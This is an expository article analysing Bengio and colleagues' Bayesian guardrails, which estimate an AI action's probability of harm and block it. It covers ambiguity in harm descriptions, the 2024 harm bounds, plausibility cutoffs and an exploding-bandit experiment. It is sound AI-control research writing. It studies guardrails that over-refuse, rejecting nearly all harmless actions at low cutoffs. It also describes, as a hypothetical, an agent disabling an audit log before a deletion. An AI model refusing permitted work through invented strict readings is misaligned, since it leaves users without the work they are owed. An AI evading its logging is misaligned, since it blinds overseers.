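# Treating the intended meaning of a harm description as a latent variable in Bayesian guardrails

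## How a guardrail can be uncertain about what "harm" means

In AI safety, a guardrail is an automatic check that estimates the harm an AI system's answer or action would cause, and blocks it beforehand if the estimate is above a set level. Developers also test models before release, but those tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, whereas a guardrail checks each actual case during use. In a Bayesian guardrail, the estimate is a probability calculated from all the data available to the system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

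People usually specify what a guardrail should prevent in ordinary sentences. For example, a company might give the instruction "Do not destroy company records" for an AI agent that tidies its file servers. That sentence is a harm description. The guardrail's calculation needs something more exact, a variable H that equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that harm take this yes-or-no form, and leaves open which definition of harm to use.

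But the sentence fits more than one such variable. Suppose the agent erases one of two identical invoices. H is 0 for a manager who takes "destroy" to mean that the information is gone, but 1 for a lawyer who thinks that every stored copy counts. They agree on everything that happened on the server but have different readings of the harm description. A reading is one definite meaning that the description could have, and the intended reading is the one its writers had in mind, if there was exactly one.

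Statisticians call a quantity latent when nobody observes it directly and they have to infer it from the data it helps to explain. An infection is latent in this sense, while the fever and the blood count are data. Bengio's proposal treats the intended reading of a harm description the same way. Evidence for it includes a retention policy, a complaint from the legal department after last year's clean-up, and the way other firms use the same phrase. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which gives the posterior. The weight of a reading is its posterior probability of being the intended one.

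### Outcomes, readings and borders

Suppose the agent now proposes to clear a folder of duplicate invoices from a shared drive. The guardrail may be unsure what will happen, because last night's backup may have failed and the "duplicates" may be the only copies left. This is uncertainty about the world, and checking the backup log would resolve it.

The guardrail may also be uncertain whether the instruction's writer intended the manager's meaning or the lawyer's. Inspecting the server doesn't help with that, but asking the writer a one-line question probably would.

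The meaning of "record" is also uncertain. A signed invoice is a record and a lunch order in a chat window is not, but a half-completed draft invoice is a borderline case, and the person who wrote the instruction might never have thought about drafts. Philosophers call words with such borderline cases vague. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call "harm" itself vague, because in edge cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

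Treating the intended meaning as a latent variable suits vagueness less well than it suits the choice between the manager and the lawyer. A guardrail can assign probabilities to several sharp borders for "record" and calculate with them. But each is the probability that the author intended that border, and the author may never have intended one that settles whether drafts count. In that case, more evidence about the author cannot identify the right border. The safety bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove hold only if the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero, and it is hard to say what that condition means when nobody intended a border. The paper refers to "ambiguities" in general and does not separate vagueness from a choice between distinct readings.

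The 2024 paper separates predicting an action's outcomes from judging whether they are harmful. In its simplest setting, a hypothesis about the world gives the probability of each state that an action could lead to, and a separate function gives the probability that the state counts as harmful. Multiplying these two probabilities for each state and summing the results gives the probability of harm. The paper suggests that a language model could generate the second function, "perhaps unreliably".

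A single probability of harm doesn't distinguish uncertainty about each case from uncertainty about what "harm" means. Suppose the function returns 0.5 for deleting a backed-up duplicate. If each deletion has an independent chance of being harmful, like a coin toss, then about fifty of a hundred such deletions would be harmful. But if the 0.5 comes from two equally weighted readings of "harm", either all hundred are harmful or none is, because the same intended reading applies to every case. One email from the legal department should then change the estimate for all hundred at once. Giving the reading its own variable lets the guardrail represent this dependence between cases.

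### Counting readings by their weights

Write *a* for the proposed action, *D* for the data and *r* for a reading. The probability of harm is then

P(H = 1 | a, D) = Σ_r P(r | D) × P(H = 1 | a, r, D)

In words: for each reading, multiply its weight by the probability of harm on that reading, and add up the products. This is the ordinary rule of total probability with one simplification, namely that the proposed action is not itself evidence about what the authors meant. The second factor contains the uncertainty about the world. If *s* runs over the possible outcomes, and h_r(s) is 1 when reading *r* counts outcome *s* as harm and 0 when it does not, then

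P(H = 1 | a, r, D) = Σ_s P(s | a, D) × h_r(s)

which assumes that the meaning of the instruction has no influence on what happens to the files.

In the invoice example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the backup failed. The probability of harm is then 0.01 on the manager's reading and 1 on the lawyer's, because the agent will certainly erase a copy. If the manager's reading has a weight of 0.8 and the lawyer's 0.2, the overall probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208. Almost all of this comes from uncertainty about what the wording means. Confirming that the backup worked would lower the figure only to 0.2, whereas learning that the manager's reading is the intended one would lower it to 0.01.

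A guardrail that follows the averaging rule blocks the action if this sum exceeds a rejection threshold, C. In *AI Scientists*, a blog post of May 2023, Bengio described the general form, which averages the answers of all the theories that fit the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and rejects an action if the probability of major harm is above a "tiny but human-chosen threshold". With C at 0.01, any reading on which the action is certain to be harmful is enough to block it once that reading's weight passes 1%. Unlikely readings can therefore block actions on their own unless C is set higher.

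Under the worst-case rule, the weights only determine which readings are plausible enough to stay on the list. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any listed reading yields. Bengio and colleagues compare the two rules using a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging amounts to a vote, which works if the majority agrees with the correct member but can let a harmful action through if it does not. Listening only to the member who predicts the most harm removes this danger, because the correct member's estimate can never be higher. The same logic applies when the members disagree about the meaning of a sentence instead of about the world. The drawback is that the most alarmed member decides every case, even when the alarm is groundless.

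It is unclear whether a guardrail that considers several readings of a harm description protects people who wrote their instructions loosely or mostly over-refuses, blocking actions that are harmless on the intended reading. Considering several readings helps when the obvious one is wrong, but when the obvious one is right, the guardrail will still block a harmless action if a stricter reading has enough probability.

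The answer depends heavily on where the weights come from, and the formula simply takes them as given. For any two readings, Bayes' rule gives

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = [P(r₁) / P(r₂)] × [P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂)]

Data that both readings predict equally well do not change the ratio of their probabilities. If the company's archive has no record of anyone objecting to or approving of a colleague erasing a duplicate, and nothing else in it bears on the point, a million more such files will leave the lawyer's reading at its prior weight. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related difficulty in reward learning, which tries to infer what people want from data such as their behaviour. Most sources of data, even in unlimited quantity, cannot identify a single underlying reward function. Where the same is true of readings, the prior in effect determines how the guardrail reads the sentence.

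### Where the idea came from

In the 2023 post, Bengio remarks in passing that the system's model of the world could include harm "as interpreted by any particular human". That December he gave a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, on getting safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. He developed the idea of keeping many interpretations of harm in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. There he argued against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit the labels. He wanted the AI to "entertain all the plausible interpretations of harm" given the whole of human culture in its data, perhaps after people had clarified in natural language which harms they cared about. He suggested that this text could come from a democratic process or a document like the Universal Declaration of Human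 Rights.

On this account, the weights come from human culture, as recorded in the data, and from a prior that favours short descriptions. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down gets a prior probability proportional to 2^−L. Bengio adds that ideas already in the human record have an advantage under this prior, because referring to an encyclopedia entry takes fewer bits than writing out a new theory. He is discussing theories about the world, but if the point also applies to readings of a harm description, a meaning that people have already written down would have a higher prior probability than one nobody has proposed. That seems reasonable, but it offers little help in choosing between two familiar meanings, such as the manager's and the lawyer's.

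Under a rule in the same post, the guardrail blocks an action if it finds a single hypothesis whose posterior probability, multiplied by the probability of harm under it, exceeds a threshold. The posterior is approximate, so it may give weight to a wrong hypothesis. Bengio calls this "not too worrisome", because it only makes the system more conservative than it should be. The serious danger is missing a correct hypothesis, since that can produce confident but false assurances of safety. By the same reasoning, a guardrail can tolerate a superfluous strict reading of a harm description but not a missing one. Ranking the errors this way is defensible when the harm is human death, which is Bengio's own example. It is much less obviously right for an agent that tidies file servers, because superfluous strict readings would make the agent useless.

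Later texts describe the February proposal in more technical language than the post does. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's post of 29 August 2024 introducing the paper on the Bayesian oracle, summarises the proposal as learning to interpret sentences as "formal random variables". A system would turn a sentence such as "the agent destroyed a company record" into a variable with a definite value in every possible outcome, so that it could compute probabilities for that variable. Several formal variables will fit the same sentence, so the ambiguity becomes a distribution over formal interpretations. The February post uses the terms "hypotheses" and "interpretations", and its closest passage is about translating hypotheses into natural language and back with as little error as possible.

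"Following Dalrymple et al.", Bengio and colleagues assume in the accompanying paper that somebody has specified harm, possibly in natural language, and that the posterior over theories already encodes any ambiguity in the specification. The attribution is loose. Dalrymple and colleagues mention "possibly ambiguous" definitions of harm and allow for a set or a distribution of safety specifications, which a system might learn. But the posterior in their discussion of world models is over theories of how the world works, and their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system has a single specification. They rank approaches to specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded, and they place a natural-language text interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2. The idea of letting one posterior cover both the world and the wording comes more clearly from Bengio's February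 post than from the position paper.

In the introduction to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues claim that keeping a distribution over interpretations of a safety specification would protect an AI from committing to a wrong one. They then turn to a different question, how to bound the risk when the true hypothesis is unknown, and return to the wording of harm only in their list of open problems. That list includes converting natural-language specifications into random variables, and overcaution, since a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. When one of the co-authors introduced the paper on an online forum for alignment researchers, he expected readers to object that the hard part was obtaining the oracle, with its posterior and its estimates of harm, and he agreed with them. In the most recent version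 of the programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the broader pattern of evidence, not surface wording alone, to anchor a statement's intended meaning.

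## The 2024 harm bound, with the reading folded into the theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove upper limits on the probability that an action causes harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown. Each theory is a complete hypothesis that gives the probability of everything the system might observe and the probability that a proposed action is harmful. They assume that the posterior over theories already represents any ambiguity in the harm description, so each theory must specify what the description means as well as how the world works. They never apply their results to two readings of a sentence, though one short passage comes close to doing so.

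### Theories that include a reading

In the earlier example, an agent wants to delete a duplicate invoice. The guardrail considers two models of the backup system, one with a healthy disk, where 1% of nightly backups fail, and one with a worn disk, where 20% fail. On the manager's reading of "Do not destroy company records", deleting the duplicate is harmful only if the backup failed. On the lawyer's reading, it is harmful either way. Pairing each disk model with each reading gives four theories.

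Let the prior probability be 0.1 that the disk is worn and 0.05 that the lawyer's reading is what the writer of the instruction meant. If the disk's condition and the writer's meaning are independent, the theory that combines the two has a prior weight of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Suppose this theory is true.

The paper imagines a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, so the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. Real theories fit the data unequally, and some start with a much lower prior, so Bengio and colleagues also consider each theory's posterior probability. Their Proposition 3.3 multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts and takes the highest product. Proposition 4.5 excludes theories whose posterior is too low, then takes the highest probability of harm predicted by those that remain.

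### Weighing alarm by plausibility

Proposition 3.3 covers data that are independent and identically distributed, which means that every observation comes from the same distribution and none influences another. For a proposed action *a* and data *D*, the guardrail looks for the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | a, τ, D)

Call the winner τ_c, the cautious theory. The guardrail then uses the probability of harm under τ_c alone, without the weight in front of it. The proposition states that, once there are enough data,

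P(H = 1 | a, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | a, τ_c, D)

where τ* is the true theory. The proof takes two steps. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, by a result on Bayesian learning that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. And τ_c won the comparison, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. If τ_c has the larger product in spite of having no larger a weight, its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true one.

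The first step works only if no two theories predict the same observations with the same probabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio P(τ* | D) / P(τ | D) on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories, a measure of how differently they predict the data. For the healthy and the worn disk, this is about 0.43 per night. Six failed backups in thirty nights would move the odds from 9 to 1 against a worn disk to more than 40,000 to 1 in favour. For two readings that predict the same backup logs, the divergence is zero, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 against the lawyer's reading however many nights are observed.

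Applying the rule anyway can turn a correct refusal into a wrong approval as accurate evidence arrives. Before the logs arrive, the highest product belongs to the healthy disk with the lawyer's reading (0.045 × 1), so the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 1 and blocks the deletion. Then the logs establish that the disk is worn. The manager's reading now has a product of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the lawyer's has 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The rule picks the manager's reading and estimates the probability of harm at 0.2, although under the true theory it is 1. With a rejection threshold of 0.25, the guardrail allows the deletion, and more evidence about the disk's wear will never reverse that decision.

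Proposition 3.3 treats a theory as a probability distribution over observations, and the probability of harm as a function of that distribution. Two readings that assign the same probabilities to all possible observations therefore count as one theory, with one probability of harm. The proposition can still handle readings that predict different observations. If the lawyer's reading makes angry emails after a deletion more likely than the manager's does, a large enough archive of emails will tell the two apart. But the proposition can't separate readings that agree on everything in the data and differ only on cases nobody has met or written about.

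### A shortlist of plausible theories

The second half of the paper drops the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, which fails when an agent's actions change what it observes next. Without that assumption, the posterior may not concentrate on the true theory, so Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall close to zero.

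Their proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, W = 1 / P(τ* | D). When a new observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule changes W to

W′ = Σ_τ P(τ | D) P(z | τ, D) / [P(τ* | D) P(z | τ*, D)]

If the true theory generates the data, *z* occurs with probability P(z | τ*, D). When W′ is averaged over all possible observations, this probability cancels the same factor in the denominator. The numerators then sum to at most 1, so the average is at most 1 / P(τ* | D), the old value of W, and W does not grow on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. Jean Ville's inequality limits the chance that W ever reaches *k* times its starting value to at most 1/k.

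For weights, this means that for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. The risk that misleading data will push the weight any lower is therefore at most δ over the system's whole lifetime, not δ for each decision.

Proposition 4.3 turns this into a limit on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

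P(H = 1 | a, τ*, D) ≤ max_τ [P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | a, τ, D)] / [δ × P(τ*)]

The numerator is the highest product of weight and alarm, as in Proposition 3.3. Dividing it by δ × P(τ*) compensates for the possibility that the true theory has lost weight, but usually makes the limit useless. In the example, with δ = 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005. Once it is clear from the logs that the disk is worn, the highest product is 0.19, so the limit on the probability of harm is 0.19 / 0.0005 = 380, far above the maximum possible probability of 1.

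Still, the formula shows what threshold Bengio's February 2024 rule would need. That rule blocks an action if the product of weight and harm is too high for any single theory. To guarantee a probability of harm of at most 0.1 in this example, the product would have to stay below 0.1 × 0.0005, or one in 20,000, for every theory, and very few useful actions would meet that threshold.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 give a much better limit by using the weights only to draw up a shortlist. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight, τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on. It keeps the theory in place *n* if

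P(τ_n | D) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τ_n | D)]

In words, a theory stays if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The number α is the plausibility cutoff. Going down the ranking, the weights fall while the running total rises, so once one theory fails the test, all those below it fail too. For the four theories in the example, before any data arrive, the test looks like this:

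| Theory | Weight | Weight divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy disk, manager's reading | 0.855 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Worn disk, manager's reading | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Healthy disk, lawyer's reading | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Worn disk, lawyer's reading | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |

The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among the theories on the shortlist. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps only the top row, and the estimate is 0.01. At 0.05, the shortlist also includes the worn disk, and the estimate rises to 0.2. At 0.02, it also includes the lawyer's reading, and the estimate rises to 1. The data and the weights are the same in all three cases.

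Proposition 4.4 states when the true theory is safe from removal. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ it stays on the shortlist at all times. This follows almost directly from the limit on how far its weight can fall: the weight stays at or above δ × P(τ*), hence above α, and the running total can never exceed 1. Proposition 4.5 adds that, under the same condition and with the same probability,

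P(H = 1 | a, τ*, D) ≤ max over the shortlist of P(H = 1 | a, τ, D)

which has to be so, because the true theory is one of those over which the guardrail takes the maximum.

### Readings that the data cannot separate

In this part of the paper, Bengio and colleagues no longer require theories to be distinct. Each theory has an index, and two indices may have the same predictions for all observations. The manager's and the lawyer's readings can therefore both be on the shortlist with the same model of the disk. The paper still writes the probability of harm as depending on the theory, so the notation would need a small change to make it depend on the index. This doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the fact that the true index stays on the shortlist.

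Bengio and colleagues give an example of such a pair. In one theory, H equals 1 when harm has occurred. In the other, H equals 1 when someone or something has recorded harm as having occurred. The two theories otherwise predict the same observations. For a file server, this is the difference between "the agent destroyed a record" and "the audit log shows that the agent destroyed a record". As long as the log is accurate, every observation fits both theories equally well, so the odds between them remain the prior odds, however much data arrives. If the log ever fails, its data will favour "recorded" over "occurred", even though people meant "occurred". Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect the right theory to prevail naturally, even if the recording has never contained a mistake.

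The difficulty is related to the alignment problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get answers from a trained system about things that its data never show directly. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the Scientist AI, attributes the problem to a lack of examples, since a system may be unable to answer questions about a variable whose values it has never seen. The talk proposes that the system learn to express its latent variables in natural language. People could then ask about destroyed records, but the word "destroyed" in their question would still have both readings.

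The shortlist still offers some protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories stay on it as long as the recording works, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. Suppose the agent proposes to switch off the audit log and then delete the only copy of a contract. The theory about recorded harm predicts no harm, but the theory about actual harm predicts harm, so the worst-case rule blocks the action. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can prevent the first instance of tampering, which would make later data misleading.

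The same reasoning applies to the manager and the lawyer. In effect, Proposition 4.5 protects against harm under every reading that fits the data and has enough prior weight. The true theory is defined as the one that generated the data, and if two readings predict the same data, that description applies to both. Only the writer's intention distinguishes them, and it doesn't appear in the formulas. A guardrail with both readings on its shortlist prevents harm under either one.

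Bengio and colleagues write in their conclusion that with more evidence "the true interpretation rises towards the maximal value of the Bayesian posterior", provided that different theories predict different observations. Theories about disks easily meet this condition. Whether readings of a sentence meet it depends on what people have written and done about cases where those readings differ, or on whether someone labels such cases for the system.

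### How low the cutoff must go

If the lawyer's reading has a prior weight of 0.05 and the guardrail's designers accept a δ of 0.1, α must be below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 when the state of the disk is known. When it is unknown, the true theory's prior weight also includes the factor of 0.1 for the worn disk, so α must be below 0.0005. A real guardrail would need to model far more than one disk. Under Bengio's prior in favour of short descriptions, a world model that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior weight proportional to 2^−100, and the limit on α shrinks in proportion.

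An example in the paper's appendix shows why the factor δ is there. It has two theories that disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones. Applied to the invoices, the first observation might be a memo from head office that calls duplicates clutter. Say that such a memo was certain to turn up if the manager's reading was the intended one, and had a 10% chance of turning up if it was the lawyer's. The memo turns up. The weight of the lawyer's reading drops from 0.05 to

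(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.0052

and since nothing later separates the readings, it stays there for good. A guardrail with α at 0.01 has now lost the intended reading permanently. One with α just below 0.005 has kept it. Had there been no memo and no other evidence about the wording, the reading would have kept its 0.05, and any cutoff up to 0.05 would have been low enough.

Bengio and colleagues took the shortlist from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studies a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The system keeps a shortlist of models of the demonstrator, built with the same formula. Its probability of taking a given action is the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist assigns to that action. With the remaining probability it defers to the demonstrator, so it defers more often when the models disagree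 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − α / P(true model), which is the same condition in another form.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α "a few orders of magnitude below" the prior weight of the true model, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight because it depends entirely on the prior. This is a serious gap for readings, because designers need to know roughly how much weight their system gives to the intended reading to choose α, yet they are using a distribution over readings because they can't be sure the system has found the intended one. They could estimate the weight by testing the system on sentences whose meaning they know, but those sentences may not be typical of the ones that cause trouble.

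A very small α isn't always impractical. In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues simulate an assistant that learns to send restaurant requests for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate models and an α of 10^−14. Over twenty runs of 32,768 steps, the assistant needed the demonstrator's help fewer than 500 times per run on average, and no client ever left. The candidate models made different predictions about the demonstrator's choices, so each answer narrowed the shortlist. But the guardrail in the 2024 paper only blocks actions, and blocking a deletion gives it no evidence about what "destroy" means.

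Cohen and colleagues also suggest easing the condition on α by letting the system collect data for a while, then treating the posterior at that point as a new prior. If the data have ruled out most of the wrong models, the true one starts with a much higher weight. In the invoice example, thirty nights of backup logs raise the weight of the true theory from 0.005 to almost 0.05, which relaxes the limit on α from 0.0005 to about 0.005. The weight rises no further because the logs resolve the uncertainty about the disk but provide no evidence about what the wording means.

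This asymmetry leads to unnecessary refusals. If one theory holds half of the total weight, a cutoff of 0.005 allows up to a hundred others on the shortlist, and a cutoff of 0.0005 allows up to a thousand. Wrong theories about disks tend to drop off as logs accumulate, but wrong readings stay if the data cannot separate them from the intended one. Suppose 2% of the weight goes to a reading on which moving a file destroys the record of where it used to be. With a cutoff of 0.005, this reading stays on the shortlist indefinitely, and an agent whose job is to tidy file servers can't move any files. Raising the cutoff to 0.03 would remove it, but then a misleading memo could remove the lawyer's reading as well. Because the cutoff depends only on weight, it can't remove a wrong reading while keeping a correct one with slightly less weight. In Bengio and colleagues' own experiment, low values of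 α made the guardrail reject almost every action.

Even calculating the shortlist is hard. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating it is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone.

### When the intended reading has no prior weight

All of this requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, an assumption statisticians call realizability. Suppose the writer of the instruction had a third meaning in mind, that plain copies are expendable but a copy with handwritten notes is a record in its own right. If this reading isn't among the guardrail's candidates, its prior weight is zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Proposition 4.3 would then require division by zero, and Proposition 4.5 would require an α below zero, which is impossible.

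When the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior can still come close to certainty in a wrong one. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a system that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The system comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one hypothesis, then in the other, and does so infinitely often.

Something similar could happen with the wording. Suppose that 80% of comments on past deletions would be complaints if the lawyer's reading were the intended one, and 20% if the manager's were. The writer actually meant something else, under which half of the comments are complaints. Getting 55 complaints in a hundred comments would not be unusual, but it would multiply the odds in favour of the lawyer's reading by 4^10, or about a million. With 45 complaints, the odds would shift by the same factor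 towards the manager's reading. In either case the guardrail would be almost certain of a reading that the writer never intended, and its output would not show the error.

Leaving the intended reading off the shortlist doesn't always lead to harm. If the lawyer's reading is on the shortlist, the guardrail will still refuse to delete an annotated copy, because that reading forbids deleting any copy. For a particular action, it's enough that some reading on the shortlist predicts at least as much harm as the intended one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a reading will be on the shortlist, and the swings in the posterior could remove it.

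Bengio's February post contains an answer to this worry, though it concerns theories about the world. He argues that if the hypotheses can be programs of any size and form, they will include a correct explanation, "at least one conceivable by a human". This argument is stronger for readings than for physics, because the intended reading was by definition in somebody's mind, while the true laws of nature may be beyond anyone's imagination. Any reading that someone can write down as a text or a program also belongs to a countable set, as the proofs require.

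In his post introducing the paper, Bengio says the bounds assume "a sufficiently broad prior", but a broad prior gives each reading little weight. Twenty equally likely readings have a weight of 0.05 each. With a thousand, each has only 0.001, and if δ is 0.1, the cutoff α must be below 0.0001. Designers who add readings to avoid missing the right one must therefore lower α to keep it on the shortlist, which also lets in more wrong readings.

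### Whether anyone can check the assumption

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned LessWrong post, mainly criticizes the guarantee's reliance on realizability, the condition that the true theory be among the candidates. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so it carries no authority of its own, but its argument deserves an answer. The post argues that the guarantee is only as good as the realizability condition. It says that verifying this condition for a system that acts in the open world would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, and that this is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The post accepts the theorems and describes its argument as a statement of what remains to be done, not a refutation.

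The post is right that the theorems give no guarantee when the list of theories is only approximately right. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a good approximation would keep some of the safety, but they don't prove it, and they concede that realizability is unattainable in many realistic settings. The charge of circularity goes too far, however, because the assumption requires only that the true theory be among the candidates with a known minimum weight, which is much less than knowing which candidate is true.

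For readings, the circularity is partly real. The designers can check that the candidates include the intended reading by showing them to the person who wrote the instruction. But if she recognises her meaning, the designers know what she meant and no longer need a distribution over readings. If she has left the company, or if many people negotiated the text over a long period, no one can do this check. The designers can then only invite many people to propose readings and give each reading some weight. This makes it less likely that the intended reading is missing, but doesn't prove that it is included.

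Bengio and colleagues never claimed to have closed the gap. The co-author who presented the paper on the Alignment Forum described its goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety, and a safety case can include assumptions supported by evidence and judgement. The 2025 version, in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, also suggests that a guardrail might avoid part of the problem by using partial explanations instead of complete theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky decision. The prior would then no longer need to give weight to a single model that is correct about everything. For the invoices, a partial explanation could be as short as "the legal department counts every copy", but someone, or the system, would still have to come up with it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio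 and colleagues claim safety only relative to the posterior, and accept that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong.

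## The exploding bandit experiment and the cost of caution

The harm bounds limit how high the plausibility cutoff α can be, but they don't determine how much useful work a guardrail with such a low cutoff would still permit. Bengio and colleagues studied this in a simulated game based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard test for systems that learn by trial and error. The agent repeatedly chooses which of a slot machine's several arms to pull and receives a random reward each time. In this version, the machine explodes if the reward is too high.

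### The game and the four guardrails

The bandit has ten arms. At the start of each episode, every arm gets a random subset of the ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten random zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 1.

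The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden vectors, each of which serves as a theory. It updates its posterior after every reward and picks arms at random, favoring those it expects to give higher rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates situations where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. In the first version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues set E to the average reward of the episode's best arm, so the best arm exploded on half of its pulls. In the 2025 version, E is an estimate of the best arm's average reward across episodes, about 4.1.

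Before each pull, a guardrail estimates every arm's probability of exploding and forbids the arms above the rejection threshold C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails. Take an arm with five features, two of which pay. With E at 4.1, these are the estimates each guardrail would make before the first pull:

| Guardrail | Vector or vectors it relies on | Estimated probability of explosion |
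|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true vector | 0.02 |
| Averaging | All vectors, counted by weight | 0.14 |
| Proposition 3.3 | The vector with the highest product of weight and harm | 0.81 |
| Proposition 4.5, with α below 1/1,024 | The most alarming vector on the shortlist | 0.81 |

The 0.81 comes from the vectors in which all five features add to the reward. Nothing has ruled these vectors out yet, and because all weights are equal, they also rank highest in the comparison in Proposition 3.3.

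### What happened over 10,000 episodes

The cheating guardrail gives up reward only where the danger is real, so it helps separate the reward lost to safety from the reward lost to ignorance. It allowed almost no deaths when C was small but many at C = 0.1, because the threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole episode. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion about 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 10% would require a C of about 0.004.

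With the averaging guardrail, the agent also had no deaths at small values of C, but at larger values it died frequently, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

The results of the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended almost entirely on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. Raising C didn't help much, because the guardrail's estimates tended to be well above the true probabilities. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Intermediate values of α gave results closer to those of averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the other one at low α, although the game breaks two of that proposition's assumptions: the data are not independent and identically distributed, and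 different vectors can make identical predictions.

The two versions of the paper report different effects of risk-taking on reward. In the first, the agent collected little reward when the guardrail's α was near 1, because it died early. In the 2025 version, taking more risk brought more reward up to a point, and early deaths reversed the trend only at C = 0.1 with high α. The main difference between the two descriptions of the game is where E lies, so the effect of risk-taking probably depends on the details of the game. Both versions report the near-total refusal at low α.

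### Why a low cutoff blocks almost everything

The refusals result from the first step of the game, when all 1,024 vectors have equal weight and the shortlist keeps roughly the first 1/α of them in an arbitrary order. At α = 0.1 that is ten vectors, and at α = 1 it is one. When α is below 1/1,024, the shortlist includes every vector, and an arm passes only if it would be safe even if all its features added to the reward.

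With C at 0.1 and E at 4.1, such an arm can have at most two features, and only about 5% of arms have so few. In 57% of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the first pull. The averaging guardrail accepts arms with up to four features, and at least one arm qualifies in 99% of episodes. Even when an arm qualifies under the cautious guardrail, learning is slow, because pulling an arm with two features gives evidence about only two of the ten hidden digits.

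Proposition 4.5 guarantees safety only if α is below δ times the true vector's prior weight. For δ = 0.1, this means an α below about one in 10,000. At that level the guardrail begins by refusing every arm that any vector makes dangerous, which made it hardly usable in this game. A middling α is far outside the guarantee and makes the guardrail behave much like averaging. The usable settings had no consistent advantage over averaging in this game.

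### How often the estimate was too low

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. For this test the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. According to the theorem, the estimate should be high enough in at least a fraction 1 − α/P(v*) of cases, where P(v*) is the prior weight of the true vector. Since P(v*) is 1/1,024, this minimum reaches zero at an α of about 0.001 and is uninformative above that. The measured frequency stayed far above the minimum at larger α.

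The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the cases that matter most, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

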